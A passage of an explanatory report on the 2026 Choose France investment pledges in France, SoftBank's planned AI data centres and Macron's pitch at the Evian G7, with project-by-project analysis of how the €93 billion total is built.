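# France's AI investment pitch as G7 host in 2026: SoftBank's data centres and the Choose France pledges

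## Background: Choose France, AI data centres and what a pledge is

Shortly before France hosted the G7 summit at Evian in June 2026, foreign companies announced large investments in the country, mostly in data centres. On 30 May, the Japanese technology group SoftBank (2026) committed to develop and run 5 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) in France, at a cost of up to €75 billion. Two days later, President Emmanuel Macron announced that investments at that year's Choose France, an annual investment summit at Versailles, totalled €93 billion (Euronews, *Macron announces €93 billion in 'Choose France' investments*, 2026). The two sums overlap because SoftBank counts €45 billion of its plan among the summit's announcements. That €45 billion is for a first phase of 3.1 GW in the northern region of Hauts-de-France by 2031.

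Both figures are what companies say they intend to spend over several years, and very little of the money would come from the French state.

### What an AI data centre is

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that customers use over a network. In an AI data centre, most of those computers carry specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which train AI models and run them for users. The developer needs a large plot near a high-voltage line. The building is fairly plain, and much of the cost lies in the equipment in and around it: transformers that lower the grid's voltage for the servers, batteries and generators for power cuts, fibre-optic links, the servers with their chips, and a cooling plant, because the chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

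Some of the 2026 announcements concern these parts rather than data centres themselves. SoftBank and Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, plan two factories at the port of Dunkirk, one for enclosures and one for power modules. The summit's press kit, Business France's *9th Summit* (2026), also lists about €90 million from the Swiss group Liebherr for a plant at Colmar that makes very large engines. Liebherr expects data centres to drive demand for these engines.

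Developers describe a site's size by its electrical power because the grid connection limits how much equipment the site can run and changes far more slowly than the chips inside. Floor area is a poor guide to computing capacity, and a chip count goes out of date as soon as the owner installs a newer generation. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. A site that drew 1 GW continuously for a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), a little under a tenth of the 90 TWh that France exported in 2024 according to the French Foreign Ministry's *8e édition du Sommet* (2025). Real consumption would be lower, since no site runs at full load all year.

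The planned data centres vary widely in size. Phoenix Group, from the United Arab Emirates, plans an 18 MW campus near Lyon as its first step in France. Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out AI computing, is aiming for 240 MW on the site of a former Bridgestone factory at Béthune. SoftBank and its partner Sesterce plan a 1 GW campus at Bosquel, in the Somme.

The cost per gigawatt varies widely between projects. Nebius puts its 240 MW at more than €8 billion, or about €33 billion per gigawatt. SoftBank's first phase works out at about €14.5 billion per gigawatt, and a 500 MW campus that the data-centre company Verne and the French investment firm Ardian plan near Paris at no more than €10 billion. Land and concrete cannot explain a gap of that size. The most likely reason is that Nebius, which sells computing, includes the computers in its figure, while a developer that lets out space can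 leave its tenant to supply the chips. The tenant is the company that rents the capacity and whose payments repay the cost. Two pledges of the same value may therefore involve very different amounts of construction.

### How the summit works

Macron launched Choose France, an event for heads of foreign companies, in January 2018, his first year in office. More than 200 company heads from about 50 countries came in 2026, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Choose France 2026* (2026). The event centres on private meetings, over 400 a year by Business France's count, at which company heads discuss their plans with the president, ministers and French business leaders. In 2026 the organisers added the Choose France Days, when factories and laboratories around the country opened to visitors before the Versailles event.

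Most of the work happens before the summit and away from it. Business France, the state agency for exports and inward investment, organises the summit, and its managers explained their methods under oath to a parliamentary inquiry in March 2025. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 7* (2025) records their testimony. According to that record, about 70 officers in the agency's offices hold some 5,000 in-depth interviews with investors a year and turn the promising ones into specifications. Every Friday the agency shows about 37 projects to the regional development agencies, which have around six weeks to offer a site. Since 2021 the offers for large projects have gone into a confidential data room, so that French regions do not compete against one another in public. The Directorate General for Enterprise, part of the economy ministry, advises when Business France doubts that a project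 is in France's interest, and the Treasury directorate screens foreign investments in sensitive sectors.

Marie-Cécile Tardieu, who runs the agency's investment side, told the inquiry that a single project takes several years to complete. An announcement at Versailles therefore comes partway through a process that began before the summit and will continue long after it. The French Treasury similarly describes the meetings as a way to move projects forward, and the summit as the occasion when investors announce their most significant ones.

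Tardieu said the president runs the event, rather than a trade minister, because large investors value direct access to political decision-makers and want to hear the same message from the whole government. She added that Britain and Sweden were trying to copy the format. Campus France's *Choose France 2024* (2024) quotes a post on X in which Macron gave his own reason, that foreign investors are good for jobs and for the regions. Personal contact does seem to matter, as The Connexion's *Foreign investors pledge more than €90 billion in France* (2026) relays reports that Macron helped to secure SoftBank's pledge on a visit to Japan. But a fixed date and a published total also give both sides a reason to announce early and to choose the larger of two possible figures.

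French companies have had their own event, Choose France – Édition France, since 2025, and its totals should not be combined with those of Versailles. At the second one, on 23 November 2026, companies presented 273 projects worth €42.5 billion, according to Xinhua's *France : 14,9 milliards d'euros de nouveaux investissements annoncés* (2026). Of these, 81 were new, and the new investment came to €14.9 billion. The summary of Euronews' *Nearly €15 billion in new investments announced at all-French Choose France summit* (2026) instead attributes the €14.9 billion to all 273 projects.

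### The yearly totals

Business France gives the following official figures for the Versailles summit.

| Year | Announcements | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11 | €2.1 billion |
| 2019 | 10 | €0.6 billion |
| 2020 | 16 | €1.8 billion |
| 2021 | 22 | €3.6 billion |
| 2022 | 35 | €10.8 billion |
| 2023 | 28 | €13 billion |
| 2024 | 56 | €15 billion |
| 2025 | 53 | €40.8 billion |
| 2026 | 71 | €93 billion |

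The first eight editions produced 231 announcements totalling about €88 billion, which is less than the 2026 total. Most of the rise comes from bigger projects. Between 2024 and 2026, the number of announcements grew by about a quarter while their total value grew sixfold. The average announcement rose from under €0.3 billion to €1.3 billion, mainly because of data centres.

Business France's heading for the series refers to announcements and amounts "investis" (invested), but the entries are the sums that companies announced at the time. The figures for 2018 to 2024 are identical in the 2025 and 2026 press kits, so nobody appears to have removed projects that companies later cut or dropped. Of the €40.8 billion for 2025, the French Foreign Ministry attributed €20.8 billion to three investments that firmed up promises from the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, where Macron had announced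 €109 billion. Adding the Paris and Versailles totals therefore counts that money twice.

### From pledge to working site

In this report, a pledge is a publicly announced intention to invest, whether backed by a signed contract or only a plan. SoftBank's releases carry the usual caution for listed companies that actual results may differ materially from forward-looking statements. A company may fail to keep even a promise to the government. At the 2025 hearing, the inquiry's rapporteur, Alexandre Loubet, recalled that General Electric had promised to create a thousand jobs in France when it bought into Alstom, the French engineering group, but that a thousand jobs were lost instead.

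Between a data-centre pledge and a working data centre lie roughly these steps:

1. Announcement. The company names a sum, and usually a capacity and a date.
2. Site secured. The developer has bought, leased or reserved a particular plot.
3. Grid contract. The developer signs an agreement for a connection with RTE, which operates France's high-voltage grid. The consortium behind Campus AI, a venture of the Emirati investor MGX with French and American partners, did so for its site at Fouju, near Paris, on 26 January 2026.
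4. Permits. The authorities grant planning and environmental permission. By May 2025 the American operator Digital Realty had its building permit for a €2 billion campus at Dugny, outside Paris.
5. Financing. Shareholders and lenders commit the money. Lenders will generally want to know who the tenant is.
6. Construction. Digital Realty had reached this point by May 2025 with a €300 million data centre in Marseille.
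7. Operation. The site draws power and serves customers, often in stages. Verne and Ardian expect about half of their 500 MW by 2030.

Developers don't always take these steps in order. One may apply for permits while it negotiates with RTE, or start on a first building before it has the money for the rest. The steps are still a better guide than the euro figures, because the summit's total counts every euro equally, whether the project has a building permit or is only an idea. In 2026, for example, the British energy supplier Octopus said it intended to invest up to €150 million in a French heat-pump factory as soon as installations reached the required level. The press kit lists this conditional offer alongside factories already under way.

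Projects also change as they advance. At the 2025 summit, the electronics manufacturer Foxconn and the French companies Thales and Radiall announced only preliminary talks about a semiconductor assembly plant. On 1 June 2026, they laid its foundation stone near Bordeaux. By then, the planned output had fallen from more than 100 million components a year by 2031 to more than 50 million a year by 2033.

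The government's 2026 press kit gives no overall completion rate. For data centres, it reports how many companies have secured a site, which is an early step. The day after the summit, Marie Lebec, a deputy from Macron's party, asked in parliament how past announcements had turned out. The economy minister, Roland Lescure, gave individual examples, including a foundation stone at Dunkirk for a project of the nuclear-fuel company Orano and its partner XTC, but no general figure (Assemblée nationale, *Sommet Choose France*, 2026).

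### Foreign investment and public money

Foreign direct investment (FDI) is capital that a company or fund in one country puts into a business in another country over which it has control or lasting influence. Buying a few shares on the stock exchange does not qualify. Several bodies measure FDI in France, each in a different way. The Banque de France, the central bank, records flows of money, including profits that foreign owners reinvest. Business France counts decisions to make physical investments in which a foreign investor holds at least half the capital. It counted 1,878 in 2025, with 47,734 jobs created or maintained. The accounting firm EY (2024) counts announced projects across Europe, and its survey is the source of the claim that France has been the continent's leading destination for seven years running.

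The Choose France total matches none of these measures. It adds up the sums that companies name for projects running to 2030 or later, although officials have treated it as evidence about FDI. The French Foreign Ministry's *6e édition du Sommet* (2023), for instance, presented that year's €13 billion as confirmation that France led Europe in attracting FDI. Sylvain Bersinger, an economist at the consultancy Asterès, was unconvinced, and pointed out to the news site Gomet' that actual inflows had fluctuated for about ten years, with a marked drop in 2023, and had not risen steadily despite the summits. His point is fair for the early editions, but it cannot settle much about the AI pledges of 2025 and 2026, which would take years to appear in the flows.

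Those pledges have already affected another investment statistic, since announced projects can count before construction begins. Business France's *Bilan des investissements internationaux en France 2025* cites United Nations figures showing that the number of projects on new sites fell by 16% in 2025 while their value rose by 22%. It attributes much of the rise in value to large AI and data-centre projects announced in France.

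The €93 billion is separate from French public spending. France 2030, the state's own investment plan, is worth €54 billion across many industries, and the government reports that more than €2.5 billion of it has gone into AI. The €93 billion is overwhelmingly money that foreign companies would have to find themselves, from their own funds, lenders or partners. States are also involved, since Abu Dhabi backs MGX and the French state's investment bank, Bpifrance, is a partner in Campus AI. Tardieu told the inquiry that investors come to France for contracts and markets, and that many would rather not take subsidies, so as to owe nothing. Her agency has an interest in saying so, and the state does help in other ways, with tax credits, sites and faster grid connections. But because no French budget contains the €93 billion, a company that withdraws does not free up its pledged sum for the treasury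 to spend on something else. The loss falls on the town that set aside the land and on whoever was waiting for the grid capacity.

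## Macron's case for France at the Evian G7

Macron used the pledges as evidence for a broader claim: France already has what AI companies need, and they should therefore build there. He and his ministers word the case a little differently each time. Laid out as an argument, it runs like this:

1. AI data centres need a great deal of electricity, and France produces more low-carbon electricity than it uses.
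2. The French grid is reliable and can bring that electricity to large sites quickly.
3. The country trains strong mathematicians and has a growing number of AI start-ups.
4. The government speeds up procedures for big projects, and has already made taxes and labour law friendlier to business.
5. France can therefore become Europe's leading country for computing capacity.

Macron's premise about electricity is the most solid. On 1 June, beside SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, he said that the nuclear industry had let France export more than 90 TWh a year for two years (*Déclaration du Président de la République en présence de Masayoshi Son*, 2026). Rose and Bridge of Reuters describe him as marketing the growing surplus and France's 57 reactors to the AI sector. If SoftBank's first phase ran at full capacity all year, it would use about 27 TWh, or about 30% of those exports. The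 Next Web's *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (2026) describes nuclear power as the only lasting strength in Macron's case that needs no foreign money.

The evidence on the grid and the procedures comes mostly from the government's own statements. Lescure, the economy minister, promised "fast access to the most reliable electrical grid in Europe" in SoftBank's release but gave no figures. He also promised that the government would work with local authorities to speed up strategic projects. Macron told Son that local authorities and RTE had prepared the three northern sites for quick connection. He also mentioned the "Notre-Dame method", his name for building large projects as fast as France rebuilt the Paris cathedral.

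Macron's best example of speed was the SoftBank deal itself. By his account, he and Son first discussed it in early April, during his state visit to Japan, and he challenged Son to be ready by 1 June, the date of Macron's own summit. Two months is quick for an agreement of that size, but it is little indication of how fast anyone can connect 3.1 GW to the grid.

France's talent is a reason to expect good AI companies there, but it adds little to the case for data centres, which need few mathematicians. A country can host data centres without having many good AI companies, and vice versa. In Bloomberg's *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026), Clara Chappaz, France's AI envoy, traces the national AI strategy of 2018 to Macron's "intuition that France had everything", and lists mathematicians, carbon-free nuclear energy and start-ups. Macron has also encouraged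 France's largest companies to become partners of Mistral, the country's leading developer of AI models, and personally welcomed the AI researcher Yann LeCun back to Paris to found a company after leaving Meta.

Macron's most quoted line, in The Next Web's English wording, is that the pledged investments would turn France into "by far the leading country hosting data centres" in Europe. In the French transcript, it comes near the end of his speech to Son, where he lists what the data centres and SoftBank's partnership with Schneider Electric would make possible. France would become SoftBank's first country for investment, then by far the first in Europe for data centres and computing capacity, and a leading producer of AI robots. Macron was describing an aim, though the line on its own is easy to mistake for a claim about the present. He also said in the speech that the project was helping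 Europe catch up in computing capacity, so France would be leading a region that is behind.

Even if all its premises are true, Macron's argument only explains why a developer who has already decided to build in Europe would choose France. A site with excellent power is of little use without customers, and the argument doesn't show that they will rent several gigawatts of capacity there.

### Why Macron needed it

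By June 2026 Macron had less than a year left in office, and French law prevents him from seeking a third term in 2027. Bloomberg reported that he had never fully achieved his ambition to turn France into a "startup nation". His programme of corporate tax cuts, labour-market reform and simpler procedures for industrial projects came to a halt in 2024, when he called a snap election and lost his majority in the lower house of parliament. Unemployment was rising, public debt had swelled during his presidency, and Bloomberg judged that his effort to reindustrialise the country had largely failed.

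Bloomberg's article gives no figures for that last verdict, and Macron views his record more favourably. In a television interview just after the summit, reported in RFI's *Emmanuel Macron defends his record* (2026), he claimed stronger armed forces, clearer diplomacy and better growth than Germany's or Italy's. He acknowledged a difficulty with the public finances and said his successor would have to return to pension reform.

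AI suited Macron's position because he could still court investors without a majority. He did much of this in person, approaching Son and negotiating a pledge from the Emirati investor MGX directly with the president of the United Arab Emirates. His advisers called the AI effort "Project Marengo", after the battle of 1800 in which Napoleon beat an Austrian army through speed and decisive action. The comparison fits Macron's approach but not his political position, since Marengo also secured Napoleon's hold on power and Macron was nearing the end of his presidency.

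### The lunch at Evian

The summit ran from 15 to 17 June, and the main session on AI was a working lunch on the last day. Bitter (2026) notes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that heads of AI companies had never before attended a working session with G7 leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came, as did Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. Macron had also invited smaller companies, including Mistral, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Japan's Sakana AI and Britain's Synthesia. Bloomberg reports that the wider guest list was meant to show that there are alternatives to the American giants.

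The lunch took on a more pressing subject after the American government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to keep foreign nationals from using its newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic disagreed but complied by taking both models offline worldwide. According to AP's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist".

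Macron warned that American companies might lose value if they could switch off access like a light. He reasoned that nobody would buy American AI that might stop working at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved countries or companies outside the United States could use the most advanced models, partly to strengthen their cyberdefences. Macron expected progress within weeks.

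As a fallback, Macron said France would put more money into its own AI industry so as not to be left behind if cooperation broke down. AP's report has no amount, date or source for this money, so the promise was much vaguer than the private pledges of two weeks earlier. Lescure made a similar argument in parliament. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he called for a sovereign French and European AI, which he said requires investment in research, infrastructure and companies. By "sovereign" he seems to have meant AI that no foreign government can withdraw, since he had just described the shock of the weekend when the order came.

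The episode helped Macron's case for European AI companies more than his case for data centres. Anthropic shut the models down in every country, so a campus at Dunkirk running these American models would have lost them too. The campus would be useful in such a crisis only if there were good European models to run on it.

### What the G7 texts contain

The investment pledges do not appear in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the text most likely to include them. The leaders adopted nine statements, and none of the titles that Macron (2026) read out in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* concerns AI or data centres. In the growth statement's single paragraph on frontier AI, the most capable models, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss its opportunities and risks further, including for productivity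 and jobs. They also encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another, but mention neither data centres nor any French project. Judging by their titles, the other statements, on subjects from Ebola to drug trafficking, seem unlikely to cover SoftBank.

A G7 text could have included an investment total. Macron said that the declaration on critical minerals had established 195 projects worth €64 billion in joint investments. But those projects were meant to reduce a dependence that the members share, whereas other members compete with France for data centres. Macron mentioned data centres once in his opening remarks at the closing press conference, as something "we all want".

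Observers disagree on how much the summit achieved on AI. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) finds that the leaders did not address stronger public guardrails on AI, or many countries' wish for sovereignty over how American and Chinese digital products operate on their territory. It attributes this to the agenda, which France had designed to avoid subjects the United States would not engage on. Bitter concedes that digital commitments made up a smaller share of the total than in 2025 but thinks their substance amply makes up for this. The two differ mostly because Chatham House looks mainly at what the leaders signed, while Bitter gives weight to the lunch and the talks on access that followed from it. Macron announced a ministers' meeting for September to finish the work on common standards.

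The summit worked as a sales pitch mainly through the people it brought to France. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told Bloomberg that Macron's AI summit of 2025 had "fundamentally changed the conversation in Europe". The deals came at other events, including Choose France and VivaTech, a technology conference where Foxconn, Nvidia and Mistral announced large infrastructure projects in the week of the G7. Euronews' *From Foxconn to Nvidia* (2026) attributes the VivaTech investment to cheap nuclear energy and local talent.

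### The comparison with Britain

France's main European competitor in AI is now Britain. Germany's best-known AI developer, Aleph Alpha, has gone to Cohere of Canada. Bloomberg gives Britain the advantage in talent because London has a high concentration of research, AI jobs and offices of the big American companies. It gives France the advantage in power because of its grid and cheaper electricity. In April 2026 OpenAI said it was pausing a data-centre project in Britain and cited energy costs and regulation, both of which Lescure and Macron present as reasons to invest in France.

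One paused project is weak evidence about a whole country, and France has lost projects too, including a €10 billion supercomputing site that the cloud company Fluidstack promised and then abandoned. Still, OpenAI's reasons closely fit the French argument. A company that needs hundreds of megawatts will care much more about the price of power than about how many researchers live nearby.

Macron also repeated to Son the claim that France leads Europe in foreign investment, which is based on EY's count of projects. France ranked ahead of Britain and Germany on that count in 2025, but Britain came first for jobs created. Data centres are unlikely to close the gap in jobs. The government expects just over 15,600 jobs from the €93 billion pledged in 2026, or about €6 million per job.

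### Whether the policy will outlast Macron

The first round of the presidential election is on 18 April 2027 and the runoff is on 2 May. SoftBank's first phase is due by 2031, so nearly all the construction would take place under Macron's successor. Bersinger, the economist who doubted the early Choose France totals, told Bloomberg that "the issue here is political uncertainty" and that he expected many of the likely successors to say they would discard Macron's legacy.

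Macron's camp has lost ground in the presidential race since June. Sondagio's *Sondage présidentielle 2027* (2026), which averages seven pollsters' latest surveys up to 17 November, puts Marine Le Pen of the nationalist-right National Rally at 33.9%, followed by the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon at 18.6%. In an Ifop poll covered by RTL's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026) on 18 November, Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister under Macron, trailed Mélenchon by four to eight points in every scenario. Earlier that month, Carbonnet's *Sondage présidentielle 2027* (2026) described a runoff between Le Pen and Mélenchon as increasingly likely.

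A Toluna Harris poll that RTL (2026) published on 6 December has since put a third candidate, David Lisnard of the free-market right, nearly tied with Mélenchon in one first-round scenario and level with Le Pen in a runoff. Pollsters warn that such projections are very fragile five months before the vote.

Le Pen's National Rally is the hardest party to predict. It has supported measures to simplify permits and speed up data-centre construction, and has recently courted business leaders. Bersinger complains that it often changes its mind, "one day being pro tech, and the next being protectionist". Judging by its voting record, the party is no threat to SoftBank's building sites, but investors don't know how it would treat foreign capital more generally once in office. Mélenchon has called for the "decolonization of technology" from American influence, which is plainly hostile to American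 cloud companies. It is less clear what this would mean for SoftBank, a Japanese investor whose data centres would probably run on American chips.

The most direct attack came from François Ruffin, another candidate of the left. Batiactu's *François Ruffin propose un moratoire sur les datas centers non souverains* (2026) reports that he called in October for a moratorium on non-sovereign data centres. His campaign's programme, Nous Président !'s *Plan DATA CENTERS* (2026), accepts that France needs computing capacity for its own researchers, administration and companies. But it argues that the terms the government promotes to developers, which are exceptional legal status, accelerated connections and lower electricity tax, are given for nothing in return, while most of the value goes to the United States. RTL's *C'est l'intention de vote qui fait le casting* (2026) notes that Ruffin has since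 withdrawn.

The opposition does not depend on his candidacy. In September, La Lettre's *La fronde anti-data centers s'organise en France* (2026) described local groups and charities trying to coordinate nationally, with SoftBank's project as their symbolic target. By then, according to Rahmoune's *Data centers* (2026), Lescure was worried enough to say that France was not immune to the anger over data centres in the United States.

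A new president could not easily remove the electricity surplus, but could substantially change the procedures and the tax treatment. So far few candidates seem to want to abandon AI altogether. Five of them debated the subject on the news channel BFMTV on 4 December, and Loupia (2026), in *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?*, found that all five wanted France to adopt AI with "sovereign" solutions, though they disagreed about taxing the technology and about European digital rules. SoftBank's campuses would qualify if "sovereign" means that the computers are in France and subject to French law, but not if it means that the owner is French.

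## What the €93 billion contains

Six data-centre projects make up about 85% of the €93 billion. The other 65 announcements are much smaller and more varied, ranging from a €2.1 million platform for sorting used clothes at Lavelanet, in the south-west, to €2 billion from the American software company Salesforce. Seven of the 71 announcements have no price. The median of the remaining 64 is about €100 million, so the average of €1.3 billion is a poor guide to what a typical company promised.

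The table shows the ten largest announcements in the summit's press kit, Business France's *They choose France* (2026). Lasting jobs are those that would remain after construction.

| Investor | Country | Amount | Data-centre capacity | Lasting jobs | Wording in the press kit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Japan | €45 billion | 3.1 GW | 900 | "commitment to develop and operate" |
| Brookfield | Canada | €10 billion | 700 MW at Escaudain | 2,400, all indirect | "expects to increase its investments" |
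| Nebius | Netherlands | €8 billion | 240 MW | 120 | "an investment of over €8 billion" |
| MGX and Bpifrance | UAE and France | €7.5 billion | none given for this site | 700 | "imminent selection of a second site" |
| Verne and Ardian | UK and France | €5 billion | 500 MW | 330 | "an investment of up to €5 billion" |
| Phoenix Group, with DC Max | UAE | €4 billion | 500 MW | 500 to 600, some indirect | "up to €4 billion of potential investment" |
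| Salesforce | US | €2 billion | – | none given | "an additional €2 billion investment" |
| VGP | Belgium | €1.5 billion | – | 5,000 | "an investment of over €1.5 billion" |
| EDP | Portugal | €1.3 billion | – | none given | "€1.3 billion in new investments by 2030" |
| Enertrag | Germany | €1.1 billion | – | none given | "€1.1 billion investment program by 2030" |

The wording of the six data-centre entries ranges from SoftBank's "commitment", the strongest, to Phoenix's "potential", the weakest. Only Nebius's figure is a minimum. But in his speech beside Son, Macron called all €93 billion "confirmed" investment and said that France announces projects only when they are certain.

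### How the total adds up

The press kit gives a total but no sum behind it, so any breakdown is an inference. The exception is the largest item, since Macron confirmed in the same speech that only SoftBank's first €45 billion counts towards it. Brookfield's entry separates the new €10 billion from €20 billion that the company had already announced in February 2025. For the other four projects, the simplest assumption is that the government took the headline figure, even where it is a ceiling. In billions of euros:

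45 + 10 + 8 + 7.5 + 5 + 4 = 79.5

That is about 85% of the €93 billion. The eight other AI entries, mostly from software and server companies, add roughly €3.1 billion, and the 57 entries outside AI add another €10.3 billion. This brings the total to €92.9 billion, close enough to the official figure to suggest that the method is right or nearly right.

If it is right, the government was careful not to recount old money but readily included uncertain money. It seems to have counted only the new part of pledges that extend earlier ones. Including Brookfield's full €30 billion would have taken the total past €110 billion. The government also left out most of Amazon's spending. According to Maddyness' *Choose France key announcements from the summit* (2026), the company had unveiled a €15 billion plan in May, but its entry in the press kit covers only four logistics sites worth a little over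 €400 million.

The total reaches €93 billion only if Phoenix is counted at its full €4 billion. Its first phase costs a little over €100 million, and counting only that phase would lower the total to about €89 billion. MGX's €7.5 billion is for a second Campus AI site, which the partners had not yet chosen. The entries for Phoenix and for Verne and Ardian give a region but no town. Together, these three pledges put €16.5 billion, about a fifth of the data-centre money, into campuses with no published address.

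Some outlets printed a larger figure than the official €93 billion. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, put the commitments for AI and data centres alone at more than €110 billion. The difference almost certainly comes from SoftBank's later phases, because replacing SoftBank's €45 billion with €75 billion in the sum above gives €109.5 billion, and adding Salesforce's €2 billion brings it to €111.5 billion. Chang also assigns the whole €75 billion to three northern sites, although those sites account for only €45 billion. The article's figure of about 10 GW of new capacity seems to come from similar arithmetic. SoftBank's full 5 GW, Campus AI's long-term target of 3 GW, and the capacities planned at Escaudain, at Béthune and by Verne and Phoenix add up to 9.9 GW.

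SoftBank's first three sites, Brookfield's two sites and Nebius's campus are all in Hauts-de-France, which would receive about €63 billion, or two-thirds of the total. The region has old industrial land and lies between the data-centre markets of Paris, London, Amsterdam and Frankfurt. But a delay to the grid there, or a change in local opinion, would affect most of the €93 billion at once.

### The smaller projects

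Outside AI, the largest sums are for warehouses and energy. VGP, a Belgian developer, plans business parks and logistics buildings on old industrial land. EDP and Enertrag would build wind farms, solar plants and batteries. The Italian steelmaker Marcegaglia is adding €600 million to its planned works at Fos-sur-Mer, near Marseille, and the packaging group Smurfit Westrock plans to spend nearly as much on its French sites. Boehringer Ingelheim, the German drugmaker, has a €500 million animal health programme that includes new vaccine capacity. The parcel company InPost and the Kazakh financial group Freedom Holding also promise €500 million each. Dozens of smaller pledges are for factory extensions, many of them at plants the investor already owns, and these are often quite specific. For example, Ferrero is putting €30 million into a line for Nutella biscuits at Nieppe, in the north, which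 it planned to start that summer.

This part of the list uses the word "investment" loosely. It includes the €250 million cost of holding the Esports World Cup in Paris, which covers hotels, transport and ceremonies, and €150 million that the drinks company Diageo will put into "people and brands". Salesforce's €2 billion includes staff and an office. The currency also looks doubtful, because the company is extending a plan of $3.5 billion to $5.5 billion. The $2 billion difference would be about €1.7 billion at the exchange rate in Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit* (2026). None of this changes the €93 billion total much, since it would still be more than €82 billion without any of the projects outside AI.

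### Brookfield at Cambrai and Escaudain

Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, invests mainly for pension funds and other institutions. It works in France through Data4, a French data-centre company it bought in 2023. Data4 has already turned former Alcatel and Nokia factories near Paris into a 500 MW group of data centres.

The first pledge dates from the AI Action Summit. AFP's *Canada's Brookfield to pour €20bil into French AI infrastructure* (2025) reported that Brookfield would invest €20 billion by 2030, including €15 billion for data centres, with a "mega-project" at Cambrai as the centrepiece. DC Byte, a market-research firm, described a campus of up to 1 GW, probably on a former air base, with work due to begin by early 2026 and a first opening in late 2027 or early 2028. *DATA4 Cambrai*, an undated entry in the industry directory Data Center Map, lists the campus as planned. Cambrai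 is not among the five sites the government had chosen by June 2026 for RTE's fast-track connection, which is surprising because it is the larger of Brookfield's two campuses.

Escaudain, the second site, has made more publicly reported progress. It is a former Usinor steelworks near Valenciennes and one of the five fast-track sites. According to *Data4 Chosen for €5bn Data Center Project in Northern France* (Oladimeji, 2026), the local authority chose Data4 and the construction firm BT Immo at the end of December 2025, and a feasibility study of about two months was to follow. On 12 June 2026, Data4 (2026) announced that the studies had been favourable and confirmed a €5 billion campus of four data centres. It set aside the next 12 months for further studies and preparatory work. On that timetable, Escaudain would still be in preparation in December 2026, with a secured site but no main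 construction.

The local authority's own outline gives a better idea of the campus. La Porte du Hainaut's *Annonce de projet d'implantation d'un campus de data center à Escaudain* (2025) puts the capacity at 700 MW gross, with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of about 1.2. PUE is the electricity that a whole site uses divided by the part that reaches the computers:

700 MW ÷ 1.2 ≈ 583 MW

If "gross" means the site's full draw, a little under 600 MW would go to computing and the rest to cooling and other equipment. The outline limits water use to 2,000 cubic metres a year, about as much as a block of 40 flats uses. That is very little for a site of this size, so the cooling system is probably closed, which uses less water but usually more electricity.

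Brookfield's figures are hard to reconcile with those of its subsidiary, Data4. Brookfield expects to put up to €30 billion into the two French campuses. If Escaudain costs €5 billion, as much as €25 billion remains for Cambrai, whose progress is harder to see. Yet Data4 plans to spend only a little over €20 billion by 2030 on all its campuses in six European countries, including Escaudain. Brookfield may be counting chips, energy supply or spending after 2030 that Data4 leaves out, but neither company has published an explanation of the difference. So far, only about half of the extra €10 billion corresponds to a project with a published price.

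The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) lists among its past work a €3.3 billion financing of Data4's European data centres. The loan is evidence that lenders have confidence in Data4 as a business, but Clifford Chance does not connect it to Cambrai or Escaudain.

### Nebius at Béthune

Nebius has the most advanced of the four projects. It is based in Amsterdam and listed on Nasdaq, so its owners are ordinary shareholders and investment funds. It emerged from the Dutch parent of the Russian internet company Yandex after the parent sold its Russian business in 2024. Nebius rents out computing power rather than space, so it doesn't need a single tenant to take the whole building.

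According to the industry directory Data Center Map, the French developer Azur Datacenter bought the site, an old Bridgestone tyre factory, in September 2025, and Nebius took a lease in February 2026. Another directory, Baxtel's *Nebius*, describes Nebius as the building's owner. The lease is more plausible because *Dutch company Nebius is setting up the first AI data center* (2026), from the regional investment agency Nord France Invest, also presents the project as a partnership with Azur. A lease would also help explain the project's speed, because Nebius could start with a site and an owner already in place.

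In February, a Nebius spokesman said the first capacity would come online by late summer and roughly half the site by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Amsterdam-based AI firm Nebius to build 240MW data centre near Lille, France* (2026). The summit's press kit in June gave looser dates, with a first phase beginning "as early as 2026" and the full site running by 2027. Baxtel lists Béthune as under construction. By Nebius's February timetable, about 120 MW should be in service by the end of December, years before SoftBank is due to finish its first phase.

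Nebius also spends enough to make the €8 billion Béthune budget believable. Euronext's *Nebius powers past estimates* reports capital spending of about $5.7 billion in a single quarter, or some €4.9 billion at June's exchange rate. That is more than half of the Béthune budget, though it was spread over all the company's sites. Nebius had also signed new cloud contracts worth more than $20 million a year per megawatt. If all 240 MW at Béthune earned that price, revenue would be about $4.8 billion a year before costs. That assumption is generous, because those contracts may include the newest chips and prices can fall before the site is full. The analyst Jacob Bourne noted in the same article that demand from outside the AI industry had yet to prove durable. Still, Nebius already has paying customers, which few data-centre developers have years before opening.

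### Verne, Ardian and Phoenix

Verne and Ardian's pledge is only partly foreign. Verne is a British-based operator that began in Iceland, but Ardian, a French private investment firm, has owned it since 2024. The pledge of up to €5 billion covers their whole 500 MW campus near Paris, meant for AI and other heavy computing.

The press kit calls the design an "AI Gigafactory", which is also the European Union's name for very large computing sites it wants to support with public money. The kit does not specify whether any of the €5 billion would come from that funding. It mentions partnerships with national and local authorities and with French industrial and financial companies, but names neither the companies nor the town. The published record therefore shows only an announcement as of June, though the partners may have made more progress in private.

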